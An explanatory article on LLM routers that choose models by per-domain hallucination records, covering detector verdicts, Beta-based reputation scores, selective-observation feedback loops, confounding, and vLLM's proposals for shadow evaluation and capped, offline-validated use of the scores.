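# Routing AI requests by hallucination record: reliability scores per model and domain, and their feedback loops

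## Routers, hallucination verdicts and reliability scores

A router is software that chooses which language model answers each request. Some routers work alongside a detector, a program that judges whether an answer contains a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement that is false or that its source does not support. The detector's yes-or-no result for one answer is a verdict. An operator who keeps the verdicts can build a record for each model by subject, such as how many of its medical answers were checked and how many were flagged. The router can then send the next medical question to the model with the lowest share of flagged medical answers.

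The proposal in this form dates from March 2026, when Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) included it in *The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* as one of twenty-one directions for the vLLM Semantic Router. This open-source router comes from the community behind vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They classed the proposal as engineering rather than research, reasoning that the building blocks exist and only need to be connected.

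### Why several models sit behind one router

Organisations use several models because no single one is best at everything. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that prices per token (a word or word fragment) differ about tenfold between models. An operator who sends every request to the most expensive model wastes money on easy questions, but the cheapest model gives poor answers to hard ones. Privacy can also limit the choice, since a hospital may have to keep patient data on its own machines, which rules out a stronger model in somebody else's cloud.

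*Architecting Cost-Aware LLM Workloads with Model Router in Microsoft Foundry* (syarlagadda, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, describes a typical fleet of models. Inexpensive models sort requests and handle casual conversation, reasoning models handle problems with several steps, frontier models do the hardest work, and specialist models handle code, images or long documents. Such fleets are now common. In an investor's survey covered in eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race*, 81 percent of enterprises were testing or running models from at least three families, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier.

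Before any model answers, the router has the request and some general facts about the models, such as price, speed and specialism. Small classifiers extract more information from the request. Liu and colleagues describe a system that computes up to thirteen signals. Checking the language, length and user's access rights takes under a millisecond. Estimating the difficulty, identifying the subject and deciding whether the question calls for a factual check require a small neural network and typically take 10 to 100 milliseconds. The subject signal is the domain label, and it comes from a classifier that the project trained on the categories of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models covering many academic subjects.

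The router chooses a model before there is an answer to check, so its choice is a prediction. Microsoft sells a router that is a trained model and predicts from the prompt which language model will do best. Much more evidence is available once a model has answered. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, list confidence scores, token probabilities, the output of verifiers and, later, the reactions of users. A cascade uses such evidence immediately, trying a small model first and passing the request to a larger one if the answer looks weak. A reliability score instead applies what detectors found in old answers to new requests, when the router would otherwise have only the prompt and the models' prices.

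The first version of the vLLM router, in September 2025, used fixed domain labels to choose between a fast path and a slower reasoning path. According to vLLM's *Beyond a Single Model* (2026), production traffic soon showed that this was too limited, because a domain label doesn't indicate privacy, language, context or whether a server is overloaded. The project then added the other signals. The reputation proposal returns to domain labels, using them to file each verdict.

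### Two meanings of hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and open with a test on the first author. They asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January if one reads them as day and month, and all three were wrong. (The right date is in autumn.)

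The other common meaning of hallucination is an error about text supplied with the request, rather than about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which an article states that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a model's summary of the article states that the regulator rejected it. Someone who knows nothing about Ebola can catch this error by comparing the summary with the article. A check against only the supplied text is a grounded check.

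A reply can be a hallucination under either meaning without being one under the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document which claims that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model replies Paris, the reply is true about the world but a hallucination with respect to the document. If the model replied Mars, it would pass a grounded check even though the statement is false. Similarly, if the hospital attaches an outdated guideline, a model that repeats the outdated dose passes, and a model that supplies the current dose from memory fails.

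Sources use conflicting terms for types of hallucination, so anyone comparing published rates has to check the definitions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for conflicts with the input and "factuality" for conflicts with world knowledge. Bang and colleagues call a conflict with the input "intrinsic" and use "extrinsic" for a conflict with the model's training data, rather than with world knowledge. By their definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, although by late 2024 the answer was wrong. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, the post that introduced the project's own detector, HaluGate, reverses these terms, using "extrinsic" for a conflict with supplied text.

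### How a detector reaches a verdict

Three kinds of detector are in common use.

- A token classifier is a small model that reads an answer, usually together with its source text, and gives each token of the answer a score for how likely it is to be hallucinated. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the task this way, with scores between 0 and 1.
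- An agreement check puts the same question to the model several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) states the premise: a model that is making something up will give more divergent answers than one that has the fact. Kalai's three birthdays are a clean case.
- A judge is another language model, usually a strong one, with instructions to assess whether the answer is accurate and faithful to its source.

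A token classifier that performs a grounded check needs a source text to check against. Agreement checks use more compute with every extra sample. A judge requires running a second large model and, as *HalluScan* (2026) points out, inherits that model's tendency to hallucinate. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 measures of model uncertainty, including repeated-sample methods, and found that their link to hallucination was often weak. Agreement checks and judges can both miss an error when, as *DECK* (2026) describes, a model repeats the same fabrication every time and the judge has the same gap in its knowledge.

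HaluGate runs a filter, then a token classifier, then an explanation step. By vLLM's figures, this adds 76 to 162 milliseconds to a request, while using a large model as a judge adds 2 to 5 seconds. HaluGate is therefore fast enough for a router to check every suitable answer in live traffic, not just a sample.

A hallucination verdict reduces the detector's token scores to a yes or no. This requires a threshold above which a token counts as hallucinated, which HaluGate sets to 0.8 by default. With a lower threshold, the same detector flags more of the same answers. A "12 percent hallucination rate" therefore depends on the model, the detector and the threshold, and two such rates are comparable only if they use the same detector and threshold. The verdict also leaves out severity, so an answer with one unsupported date counts the same as one with a wholly invented treatment plan.

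### One medical question through the cycle

Suppose a hospital runs two models, A and B, behind one router. A nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult. The hospital's software attaches the relevant page of its drug handbook, which gives 4 grams.

A classifier reads the question and assigns the domain label "medicine". The router then looks up its records. Each cell in the records holds the verdicts for one model in one domain. A cell's reputation score is its estimated hallucination rate, so lower is better. In the simplest version, the score is the number of flagged answers divided by the number of checked answers. The percentages below are illustrations from Chen and colleagues' proposal, not measurements, and the counts are invented to match them.

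| | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 of 200 flagged (12%) | 4 of 200 flagged (2%) |
| Model B | 4 of 200 flagged (2%) | 24 of 200 flagged (12%) |

Model B has the better record on medical questions, and its price and speed are acceptable, so the router sends the question there. B answers that the limit is 4 grams, or 6 grams under supervision. The detector compares this answer with the handbook page, finds no support for the 6 grams, and returns the verdict "hallucinated". B's recorded hallucination rate in medicine rises from 4 in 200 (2.0 percent) to 5 in 201 (2.5 percent). B still has the better record, so the next medical question also goes to B.

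If B's medical cell had held only five verdicts, none of them flagged, the new flagged verdict would have changed the outcome. It would have raised the share flagged to 1 in 6, about 17 percent. On raw counts that is worse than A's 12 percent, so the router would send the next medical question to A.

Model A did not receive the paracetamol question, so it got no verdict, and its medical cell still shows 24 in 200 however much its maker may have improved it since. This is selective observation, in which the router receives a verdict only for the model it chose. Moslem and Kelleher contrast such records with full-feedback data, in which every candidate model has answered every query. Full feedback is expensive to collect, and each new model adds to the expense. They describe a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues that learns from records in which only the model in service at the time answered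 each query, and corrects statistically for how those models were chosen.

The scores determine which model answers, the choice of model determines which cell receives the next verdict, and the verdict changes the scores. Liu and colleagues describe their router in control-engineering terms, with detectors as the sensors and a policy-adjustment mechanism as the controller. The comparison is fair, except that the detectors cover only the model the controller last picked, whereas a thermostat's sensor reads the room's temperature whether the heating is on or off. A good model with an unlucky start can therefore stay unused, a problem known as lock-in.

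Selection also happens before the router chooses a model, because HaluGate needs supplied text to reach a verdict. If the nurse had asked the same question without attaching the handbook page, HaluGate would have marked the answer "unverified" and produced no verdict. The score in a medical cell that draws on HaluGate therefore covers only questions that came with documents, and it may or may not apply to other medical questions.

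The steps of the cycle up to the verdict already exist. The step from verdicts to routing was still a plan in March 2026, when Chen and colleagues wrote that the verdicts were "logged but not fed back into routing decisions". Elsewhere in the same paper they describe the feedback in the present tense, which is easy to misread as a report of a working system. An audit in vLLM's *feat* (2026), a July specification for the missing part, found no production component that turned HaluGate's results into scores per model and domain.

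### Three views on using the scores

Chen and colleagues propose feeding the scores back to the router in real time. The detector already runs on factual traffic, so this requires no extra data collection. Among the models that meet the limits on cost and delay, the router can send each fact-seeking request to the one with the lowest score in the request's domain.

The July specification, from the same project four months later, is much more cautious. It warns that "Correlation is not a causal quality estimate" and would give the scores only a bounded influence, after a minimum number of verdicts and a comparison with fixed baselines. Shadow evaluation, which scores a routing rule on real requests without affecting what users receive, would come first. The scores would be a reason to examine a model more closely, with separate tests to determine its quality.

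A third position is that, because of selective observation, the router should keep exploring by deliberately sending some requests to models that do not currently look best, in order to learn about them. The idea comes from the mathematics of bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a player must divide a limited number of pulls between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Moslem and Kelleher survey several routers of this type. Users whose requests are used for exploration may get worse answers, which is a serious objection in medicine.

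An operator can combine the three by using separate tests to decide which models are eligible for medical questions, choosing among those by live scores, and sending a small share of requests to the runners-up to keep their records current. vLLM (2026) includes two of these pieces in its roadmap for the second half of the year: reputation routing, with shadow mode among its first requirements, and a benchmark for safe exploration.

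## The case for feeding verdicts straight back into routing

Chen and colleagues argue for reputation routing in three short paragraphs. Because HaluGate supplies the verdicts, it needs no new model or human labelling.

### From prompt to verdict

HaluGate consists of three small models, all based on ModernBERT, a compact network that reads and classifies text but does not write it.

The first model, Sentinel, takes about 12 milliseconds to classify a prompt by whether its answer will need fact-checking. "When was Einstein born?" needs a check, unlike a request for a poem about autumn. Skipping prompts that don't need checking saves time and avoids false alarms, such as a warning that a poem contains unsupported claims. vLLM trained Sentinel on 50,000 prompts from 14 datasets and reports 96.4 percent accuracy on validation data.

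Sentinel also exempts most programming requests. vLLM lists "Debug this Python code" among the prompts that need no check, and the training data for that category included programming tasks. This fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' example, in which a model hallucinates on 2 percent of coding queries. A coding cell would mostly collect verdicts on factual questions about programming, such as which release of a library introduced a function, so its score would not measure how good the model's code is.

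The second model is a token classifier, which runs once there is an answer and a source text to compare it with. In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. A lookup tool returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the language model's answer gives the date as 1950 and the height as 500 metres. The classifier keeps the tokens that score above the threshold and merges neighbouring ones into spans, here "1950" and "500 meters".

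The third model compares each span with the source and puts it in one of three classes:

- Contradiction means that the source conflicts with the claim. HaluGate gives this a severity of 4.
- Neutral means that the source neither supports the claim nor conflicts with it. The severity is 2.
- Entailment means that the source does support the claim, so HaluGate drops the flag as a false alarm.

Both Eiffel Tower errors are contradictions. The "6 grams under supervision" in the hospital example would probably be neutral if the handbook page doesn't cover supervised doses.

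The third model is needed because the token classifier is not very good by itself. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, is 59 percent. According to vLLM, it misses nearly half of all hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false alarms. The third model can remove false alarms but cannot recover hallucinations the classifier missed. vLLM also trained a single model to find and classify errors in one step, but its F1 score was only 21.7 percent.

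HaluGate adds a median of 76 milliseconds, including 12 for Sentinel. An unusually slow check adds 162 milliseconds, the sum of the components' 99th-percentile times. Long sources take longer still, with about 365 milliseconds for detection alone on 16,000 tokens. Few users would notice these delays, since a language model typically needs 5 to 30 seconds to write its answer.

The counter needs a single verdict per answer, however many tokens look suspicious. vLLM Semantic Router's *TruthLens* (2025), a design document for the same router, proposes combining the probabilities p of all tokens above the threshold:

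score = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Two suspicious tokens scored at 0.9 and 0.8 give the answer a score of 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. An answer counts as hallucinated if its score reaches a second threshold. This formula treats tokens as if they were independent, so a long answer with many slightly suspicious tokens can get a very high score. The alternative in the design document is to use the score of the worst span, which would be 0.9 here. A model that writes long answers can end up with a worse reputation under the first formula.

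### From verdicts to a score

Chen and colleagues propose a counter for each cell and a standard statistical method for estimating a rate from yes-or-no results. The method treats each verdict in a cell as the toss of a biased coin, with an unknown probability of landing on "hallucinated". A Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), describes what the router believes about that probability. The numbers a and b work like imaginary earlier verdicts, a of them flagged and b of them clean. If the detector then flags k of n real answers, the belief becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the estimated hallucination rate is its mean:

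(a + k) / (a + b + n)

To update the score after a verdict, the router adds 1 to one of two numbers.

Suppose the router starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and the detector has checked 100 medical answers from each of two models. It flagged 12 answers from one model and 2 from the other, matching the percentages Chen and colleagues use as an illustration.

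| | Flagged | Updated belief | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 of 100 | Beta(13, 89) | 12.7% | about 7 to 20% |
| Model B | 2 of 100 | Beta(3, 99) | 2.9% | about 0.6 to 7% |

With a hundred verdicts, the intervals are wide enough that B's rate could plausibly be more than twice the estimate. The probability that B's rate is lower than A's is still above 99 percent. A hundred verdicts are therefore enough to choose between models this far apart, but not between models that differ by a percentage point.

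Chen and colleagues don't specify a and b, but the choice affects whether new models get used. Beta(1, 1) has a mean of 50 percent, so a newly installed model would start with that score. A router that always picks the lowest score would never try it while any established model was available. It is more sensible to start from the typical rate for the operator's models. If that rate is 5 percent, Beta(1, 19) has the right mean and counts as much as twenty verdicts.

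This starting point also prevents the overreaction in the hospital example, where one flagged answer in six gave model B a raw rate of 17 percent and sent the next medical question to A. With Beta(1, 19), B would keep the medical questions, because its score would be 2/26, or 7.7 percent, while A's score, from 24 flagged answers in 200, would be 25/220, or 11.4 percent. An operator could also base a new model's starting point on a test, because HaluGate can run offline on question-answering benchmarks, according to vLLM.

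Each cell keeps only its most recent 1,000 verdicts, so results from before a model update eventually drop out. The window also limits precision. With 20 flagged answers in a full window, the 95 percent interval for the flag rate runs from about 1.3 to 3.1 percent. The later section on stability covers whether this window size suits both busy and quiet cells.

### The routing rule and what it could gain

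Among the models within the limits on cost and delay, the router picks the one with the lowest score in the request's domain. Suppose the hospital adds model C, which has a medical score of 1 percent and ten times B's price. A routine question with a tight price limit still goes to B, while a question with no limit goes to C.

If half of the requests are medical and half are about coding, Chen and colleagues' illustrative rates give models A and B the same overall hallucination rate of 7 percent, so an overall ranking would show a tie. Splitting the record by domain would show which model is better in each, and sending each request to that model would cut the rate to 2 percent.

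Real models do show reversals of this kind, at least in accuracy. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 models on 21 datasets and found that none led in every domain. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 82 percent of medical exam questions correctly but solved only 25 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B showed almost the opposite pattern, scoring 49 percent on the medical questions and 77 percent on HumanEval. However, on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, the DeepSeek model scored 65 percent and the Qwen model 28 percent, a reversal that a single "coding" score would have hidden. The benchmark counts wrong answers of every kind, including arithmetic slips and code that fails its tests, so it is only indirect evidence about hallucination.

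*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) collects the benchmark's average accuracies for small models, which give a rough idea of what a simple table could achieve.

| How the model is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| The best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| The best router tested | 71.9% |
| The best model for each dataset, in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A correct model for each question, if there is one, in hindsight | 91.6% |

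A perfect table with one preferred model per dataset would gain about 5 percentage points over the best single model, slightly more than any of the tested routers gained, including those with neural networks trained for the purpose. Li and colleagues suggest that much of what routers gain may come from coarse distinctions, such as telling mathematics from code, which a table of scores can also make. But 5 points is only about a fifth of what choosing the best model for each question would gain. A live table would also gain less than the perfect one, because it must estimate the rates from limited data and because a label such as "medicine" is broader than a single dataset.

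The rule gives all of a domain's traffic to the leading model, even if the scores are as close as 2.0 and 2.1 percent. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues call the adjustable setting "routing weights", which suggests that models might share the traffic in proportion to their records, but they don't say which version they prefer. They measure success by the hallucination rate in each domain. If that rate also comes from HaluGate, it could fall because the router has shifted traffic to models whose errors HaluGate tends to miss.

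### Why use live verdicts?

The most practical argument is that the verdicts already exist. This holds only for operators who have turned on HaluGate, which the vLLM Semantic Router documentation page *Hallucination Detection* lists as disabled by default. Operators enable it separately for each routing decision and choose whether the router adds a warning to a flagged answer's message headers or text, blocks the answer, or just logs the verdict. For an operator who already runs the checks, reputation routing adds only a table of counters and a quick lookup. The main obstacle that Chen and colleagues name is the number of verdicts per cell.

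Chen and colleagues did not measure how reputation routing affects hallucination rates, because the link from the log to the router did not yet exist. Their claim that Sentinel and HaluGate together "close a loop" conflicts with Opportunity 2, the part of the paper that proposes reputation routing, and is best read as a plan.

Pooling verdicts from many applications also produces usable scores sooner. A hospital application with 30 checked answers a day from one model would need over a month to fill that model's window of 1,000 verdicts. Forty such applications behind a shared router would fill it in less than a day, and a new application could use the scores from its first request. Chen and colleagues cite research on AI agents to support pooling. In one study, agents that reflected only on their own sessions learned narrow corrections, while lessons drawn from many sessions transferred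 better. In another, a store of error patterns from earlier sessions improved identification of faulty steps by up to 19.8 percent. Both studies examine how agents learn from mistakes, not how to choose models by their hallucination records, so they support the proposal only by analogy. Pooling also assumes that the applications handle similar questions. A model that is reliable on drug doses may be poor at summarising radiology reports, and a shared "medicine" score would average the two.

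Chen and colleagues also argue that information in the request cannot guarantee a correct answer. A model may suit a query's domain "yet still hallucinate on a specific fact". The label "medicine" is the same whichever model answers, so evidence about the models has to come from elsewhere. Benchmarks are one source, but they don't contain the hospital's own handbook or reflect the way its nurses ask questions. Live verdicts come from the material the hospital cares about.

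*The Routing Plateau* (2026) gives this argument some experimental support. It compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that many reached about the same accuracy, far below that of an ideal router. More training data and larger networks helped only a little. The paper proposes that this is because all these routers have to predict whether a model will succeed before it has written anything. It suggests using evidence from an actual attempt, such as part of an answer or the model's confidence in it.

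HaluGate's verdicts come from actual attempts, but at earlier questions. A low medical score means that B is seldom flagged on medical questions, but it doesn't show whether B knows the answer to this one. The same experiments showed that existing routers already capture broad patterns of model ability, such as a domain average would add, and fail mainly on individual hard questions. In Li and colleagues' tests, two of the leading routers answered only about a quarter of the questions that at most three of the twenty small models could answer, and a domain score would not help with those. The plateau is therefore a better argument for checking each answer before the user sees it than for averaging old checks.

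Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for feedback in general. They treat routing as a contextual bandit problem, a version of the slot-machine problem in which the player sees some information before each pull. Some methods for such problems have a total shortfall against the best fixed policy that grows only with the square root of the number of requests. Ignoring constants, the shortfall would be about 100 good answers after 10,000 requests, or 1 percent, and about 0.1 percent after a million. But when the player sees only the result of the chosen option, the methods with this guarantee need to explore. Always choosing the lowest score, as in Opportunity 2, involves no exploration and so lacks the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to the quality measure the router receives, so it would cover performance as judged by HaluGate, not necessarily actual accuracy.

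### Extending the record to other failures

A model that rarely hallucinates can still be a poor choice if it ignores half of the question or keeps calling the wrong tool. In Opportunity 4, Chen and colleagues propose recording several kinds of failure for each model and domain. HaluGate would supply the hallucination verdicts, and other parts of the router would supply safety scores, whether tool calls succeeded, and signs in the user's next message that the answer was unsatisfactory.

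Their main evidence that models fail in characteristic ways is *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026). Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues gave a language model about 7,000 wrong answers, sampled from 83 models on 35 datasets, and asked it to find the first major error in each. Where possible, they also gave it correct answers from other models for comparison. The model then grouped the errors into 17 categories. To check the categories, they had another model choose between the assigned category and a random alternative. It picked the assigned one 92 percent of the time, but the test is fairly easy because a random alternative is often obviously wrong.

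The profiles did differ. Among the models compared on one benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite left out required content most often but made the fewest formatting errors, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was more prone to logic errors. On another benchmark, factual errors were unusually common in health questions, more so than in history questions. These models are old, so their profiles are of little use to an operator today. The profiles also show how each model's errors divide among categories, not how often it errs, so a model that rarely makes mistakes could have a high proportion of factual errors and still hallucinate less than its rivals.

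Errors of logic were the most common category, followed by missing content, while factual errors ranked only eleventh. This is a problem for routing based on hallucination alone. An answer that leaves out the difficult part of a question contains fewer claims for HaluGate to flag, so omissions could improve a model's score. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues do suggest choosing models with fewer hallucinations for medical use, but as a preference an operator might apply after seeing the full profile.

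Chen and colleagues would also split the records by the tools available to the model. In one of their illustrations, a model on coding tasks with three particular tools has a 2 percent hallucination rate, a 91 percent success rate for tool calls and an 8 percent rate of getting stuck in repeated attempts. Each answer can update all three rates, so tracking more kinds of failure need not reduce the data behind each rate. Splitting by tools does reduce it, because ten models and fourteen domains make 140 cells, and five sets of tools turn them into 700.

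Changing models during a long session can also hurt performance. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model that took over another's conversation performed 4 to 13 percentage points better or worse. They propose that the router record the outcome of each handover and avoid harmful ones, even when the new model has the better score. They also suggest removing a failed step from the conversation and having a more suitable model redo it, so that the mistake doesn't affect later answers. In an experiment on question answering with search, this kind of repair raised accuracy by 5 to 5.5 points. The same records would also trigger an alarm when a model's quality changes suddenly.

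Chen and colleagues classify this extension as research, unlike the hallucination score. The main difficulty is combining different failures into one ranking. Suppose one model hallucinates on 2 percent of tasks and fails 9 percent of its tool calls, and another hallucinates on 4 percent and fails 3 percent. If both failures count equally, the totals are 11 and 7, and the second model ranks higher. If a hallucination counts ten times as much as a failed tool call, the totals are 29 and 43, and the first model ranks higher. Chen and colleagues suggest learning the weights from how sessions turn out, or showing operators the models that no other model beats on every count.

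## The case for restricting live scores and testing models separately

Weighing hallucinations against failed tool calls makes sense only if each rate is reliable by itself. In July 2026, the vLLM project listed its requirements for letting hallucination rates influence routing. A stricter approach is to compare models on the same questions and rely little on live verdicts.

### The July audit and Router Learning

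Most of the raw data for the missing scoring component already existed. In January, vLLM (2026) had introduced Router Replay, a log that records which signals a request triggered, which model the router selected, and the contents of the request and response. In June, vLLM (2026) presented version 0.3 of the router as ready for production and easier to inspect. By vLLM's audit on 15 July, the log also had fields for HaluGate's results. But the scoring component would also need to know which version of a model had answered, and the log sometimes recorded only the model's logical name, such as "model B".

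In its roadmap, vLLM kept Chen and colleagues' "engineering" label for reputation routing but added that the label "does not mean production actuation is already implemented or approved". The roadmap's first stage was to identify model versions, build a program to compute the scores, and run it in shadow mode.

By August, vLLM had closed the issue containing the specification. That doesn't prove anyone built the feature, since the project also closes issues for other reasons, such as splitting them into smaller ones. The project released version 0.4.0 of the router on 27 September, but the roadmap had not promised that the release would include every planned item.

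The scores were meant for Router Learning, the part of the router that adjusts the choice of model based on earlier results. vLLM's *Router Learning adaptation, protection, experience, and recipe-learning roadmap* (2026) allows it to change the selected model only within a set of candidates that the router has already validated. Changes to the routing rules happen offline, where people can review and reverse them. If the hospital's rules keep patient data on its own machines, Router Learning could move a question from model B to model A, but not to an outside model, however good that model's score.

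vLLM's *Harden the Router Learning runtime contract* (2026) describes the sequence for each request. After a protection check, a learning strategy proposes a model, and a further protection step governs the switch. In observe mode, the router records the proposal without acting on it. In apply mode it acts, and an operator can exempt particular routing decisions from learning altogether. This online path existed in July, and other software could already report outcomes to it. Storage that survives a restart was unfinished, as was sharing between several copies of the router.

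### What each requirement prevents

vLLM would attach several labels to each verdict: the model's name and version, the version of the list of domains, the router's configuration, and the verdict's origin. Without the model version, an update would mix two different records. If B's old version had 24 flagged answers in 200 and its new version had 4 in 200, the combined 7 percent would describe neither.

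Changes to the detector cause a similar problem. Suppose the hospital lowers HaluGate's threshold so that it flags more answers. Because B receives the medical questions, its score soon includes many verdicts made under the stricter setting, while A's score is still based on old ones. B's score then worsens relative to A's, although neither model has changed.

A minimum number of verdicts protects against lucky starts as well as unlucky ones. A model with no flags in five verdicts could still have a true flag rate of up to 45 percent, using a one-sided 95 percent limit. That limit falls to about 10 percent after 30 clean verdicts, 3 percent after 100, and 1 percent after 300. vLLM doesn't set a minimum, but one much below 100 would let models through on very little evidence.

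Older verdicts would also count for less. With a half-life of 30 days, for example, a verdict from 90 days ago counts an eighth as much as a new one, so a model can't keep its traffic just because it did well last year. But this weighting conflicts with the minimum in cells that get few verdicts. At one verdict a day, a cell's total weight never exceeds that of about 44 new verdicts, so it can't reach a minimum of 100. A half-life of 90 days raises the limit to about 130, but the score then takes longer to reflect a change in the model.

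Each score would include its uncertainty, such as the interval from the Beta method. If B's interval is 1 to 5 percent and A's is 2 to 6 percent, there is no good reason to move traffic between them. vLLM also rules out confident changes based on sparse or stale evidence.

The router needs a separate rule for answers that HaluGate couldn't check. vLLM's *research* (2026), an issue about learning from outcomes in general, says that neither silence nor a response without a technical error is enough evidence of a good answer. This matters for HaluGate, which marks many answers "unverified". Suppose HaluGate flagged 4 of B's 200 checked answers and couldn't check another 800. If the router counted the unchecked answers as clean, B's rate would drop from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, and models that often answer without documents would look especially reliable.

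The specification also keeps the verdicts separate from the scores computed from them. If the hospital discovers that HaluGate ran with the wrong settings for three days, it can recompute the scores without the verdicts from those days. A router that stored only "24 of 200" couldn't do this, because the total doesn't show which verdicts came from which days. A background program would compute the scores and publish them as snapshots, so no request would wait for the calculation. Rollback is fairly simple, because the operator can restore an earlier snapshot or switch the scores off.

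Snapshots also help when several copies of the router run at once, each with its own memory. If a cell gets 30 verdicts a day and four copies share the traffic, each copy gets seven or eight and would take about two weeks to collect 100. A single router would take three or four days. In the meantime, two copies might rank A and B differently. One option in vLLM's *Define distributed Router Learning state semantics* (2026) is for all copies to load a shared snapshot at intervals. A copy whose data is missing or out of date would route without the scores, use its local records, or switch to observe mode.

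Even a well-supported score would have a capped influence on the choice of model, and it could not override access rights or safety rules. vLLM doesn't specify the cap. Suppose the router ranks models on a 100-point scale and reputation can add or subtract at most 5 points. Reputation could then reverse a gap of less than 10 points, but a model 30 points behind would stay behind even with a perfect record. The cap also limits the damage from an unnoticed bias in the detector. The router would log a reason for every change it made, so the hospital could find out why a question about paracetamol went to model A.

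Two models with similar records might still swap places repeatedly as new verdicts arrive. vLLM's *research* (2026), a July issue about coordinating automatic changes across the system, calls for waiting periods and a limit on the number of changes. Both measures would also suit reputation scores.

### Why a lower score may not mean a better model

The warning that "Correlation is not a causal quality estimate" applies because the scores show only how each model did on the questions it received. An operator wants to know what would happen if model B answered the questions that now go to model A, and the scores can't show that directly.

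Suppose the router's difficulty signal sends most hard medical questions to A and most easy ones to B. The following numbers are invented:

| | Easy questions flagged | Hard questions flagged | All questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 200 (5%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |
| Model B | 48 of 800 (6%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 88 of 1,000 (8.8%) |

A does better on both easy and hard questions, but its overall score is worse because more of its questions are hard. A router that used the overall scores would send everything to B, raising the flag rate across all 2,000 questions from 10.9 percent to 13 percent. Sending everything to A would lower it to 10 percent. Separate scores for easy and hard questions would fix this example, but they wouldn't help with differences that the router doesn't record, such as how clearly the attached handbook page is written.

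Events outside the router can also make the results misleading. If the hospital replaces a confusing handbook in the same week that it turns on reputation routing, hallucinations may fall because of the new handbook. vLLM warns against crediting one change with results that may come from others made at the same time, so it requires a comparison with fixed baselines, such as always using B for medicine. For a fair comparison, the requests must be similar and come from the same period. If both methods improve by the same amount, the improvement should not be credited to the scores.

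Old logs can sometimes replace such a comparison. vLLM's *research* (2026), a companion issue about training a router on past sessions, allows a statistical correction if the log contains the probability with which the router chose each model. If A had a 10 percent chance of receiving a certain kind of question, each verdict on A can be counted ten times. If A had no chance of receiving such questions, there are no verdicts to scale up, and vLLM proposes reporting the gap instead of guessing. There are many such gaps when a router always picks the model with the lowest score.

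### Giving every model the same questions

The most direct solution is to collect full feedback by having every candidate model answer every question. This produces a table with a row for each question and a column for each model, as in LLMRouterBench. Developers can train a router on this table to predict which model will do best, or average each column by domain.

Testing models separately removes selective observation, because nobody chooses which model gets a verdict. It also removes differences in case mix. If A and B from the table above answered the same 500 easy and 500 hard questions, and their rates for each type stayed the same, 10 percent of A's answers and 13 percent of B's would be flagged, so the better model would also have the better score. An operator whose traffic contains more hard questions could give those more weight without rerunning the test.

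Using the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the detector flags both models on 70 of the 1,000 questions, only A on 30 and only B on 60. B's rate is 3 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.1 to 4.9. If A and B had each answered a different random set of 1,000 questions, the interval would be about 0.2 to 5.8, because some of the difference would come from one set happening to be harder. Matching the precision of the shared test would take about 2,300 questions per model.

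The disadvantage of testing models separately is that a full table for K models requires K answers and K checks per question, while live routing requires one of each. With ten models, fourteen domains and 500 questions per domain, the operator must pay for 70,000 answers and 70,000 checks. At HaluGate's median speed, the checks take about an hour and a half. Writing the answers one at a time, at 5 to 30 seconds each, would take between 4 and 24 days, though many can run in parallel. Adding another model later requires 7,000 new answers, and the old answers remain usable as long as the other models haven't changed.

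Some of the money spent on offline testing pays for better checking. No user is waiting, so the operator can use a large judge model that takes several seconds, or ask a pharmacist to review a sample of the answers. If a better detector becomes available later, the operator can use it to recheck the saved answers. But giving every model the same questions doesn't correct for a detector that misses more of one model's errors than another's. Both the live score and the offline test could then favour the wrong model.

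Shadow evaluation applies the same method to live traffic. The nurse receives B's answer to the paracetamol question as usual, while A answers a hidden copy and the detector checks both. Running this on 5 percent of requests adds 5 percent to the number of answers generated with two models, but 45 percent with ten, because each sampled request then needs nine extra answers. Shadow evaluation can take much less computation if the router only logs which model the scores would have chosen. This measures how often the new rule would change the routing, but not whether the changes would be improvements, since the other model never answers.

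Hidden copies are subject to the same privacy rules as the original request, so the patient's data still can't be sent to a model in an outside cloud. A shadow model with access to tools must not place a second prescription order. In a longer conversation, the shadow model has to continue from the live model's earlier replies, so the test doesn't show how it would have handled the conversation from the start.

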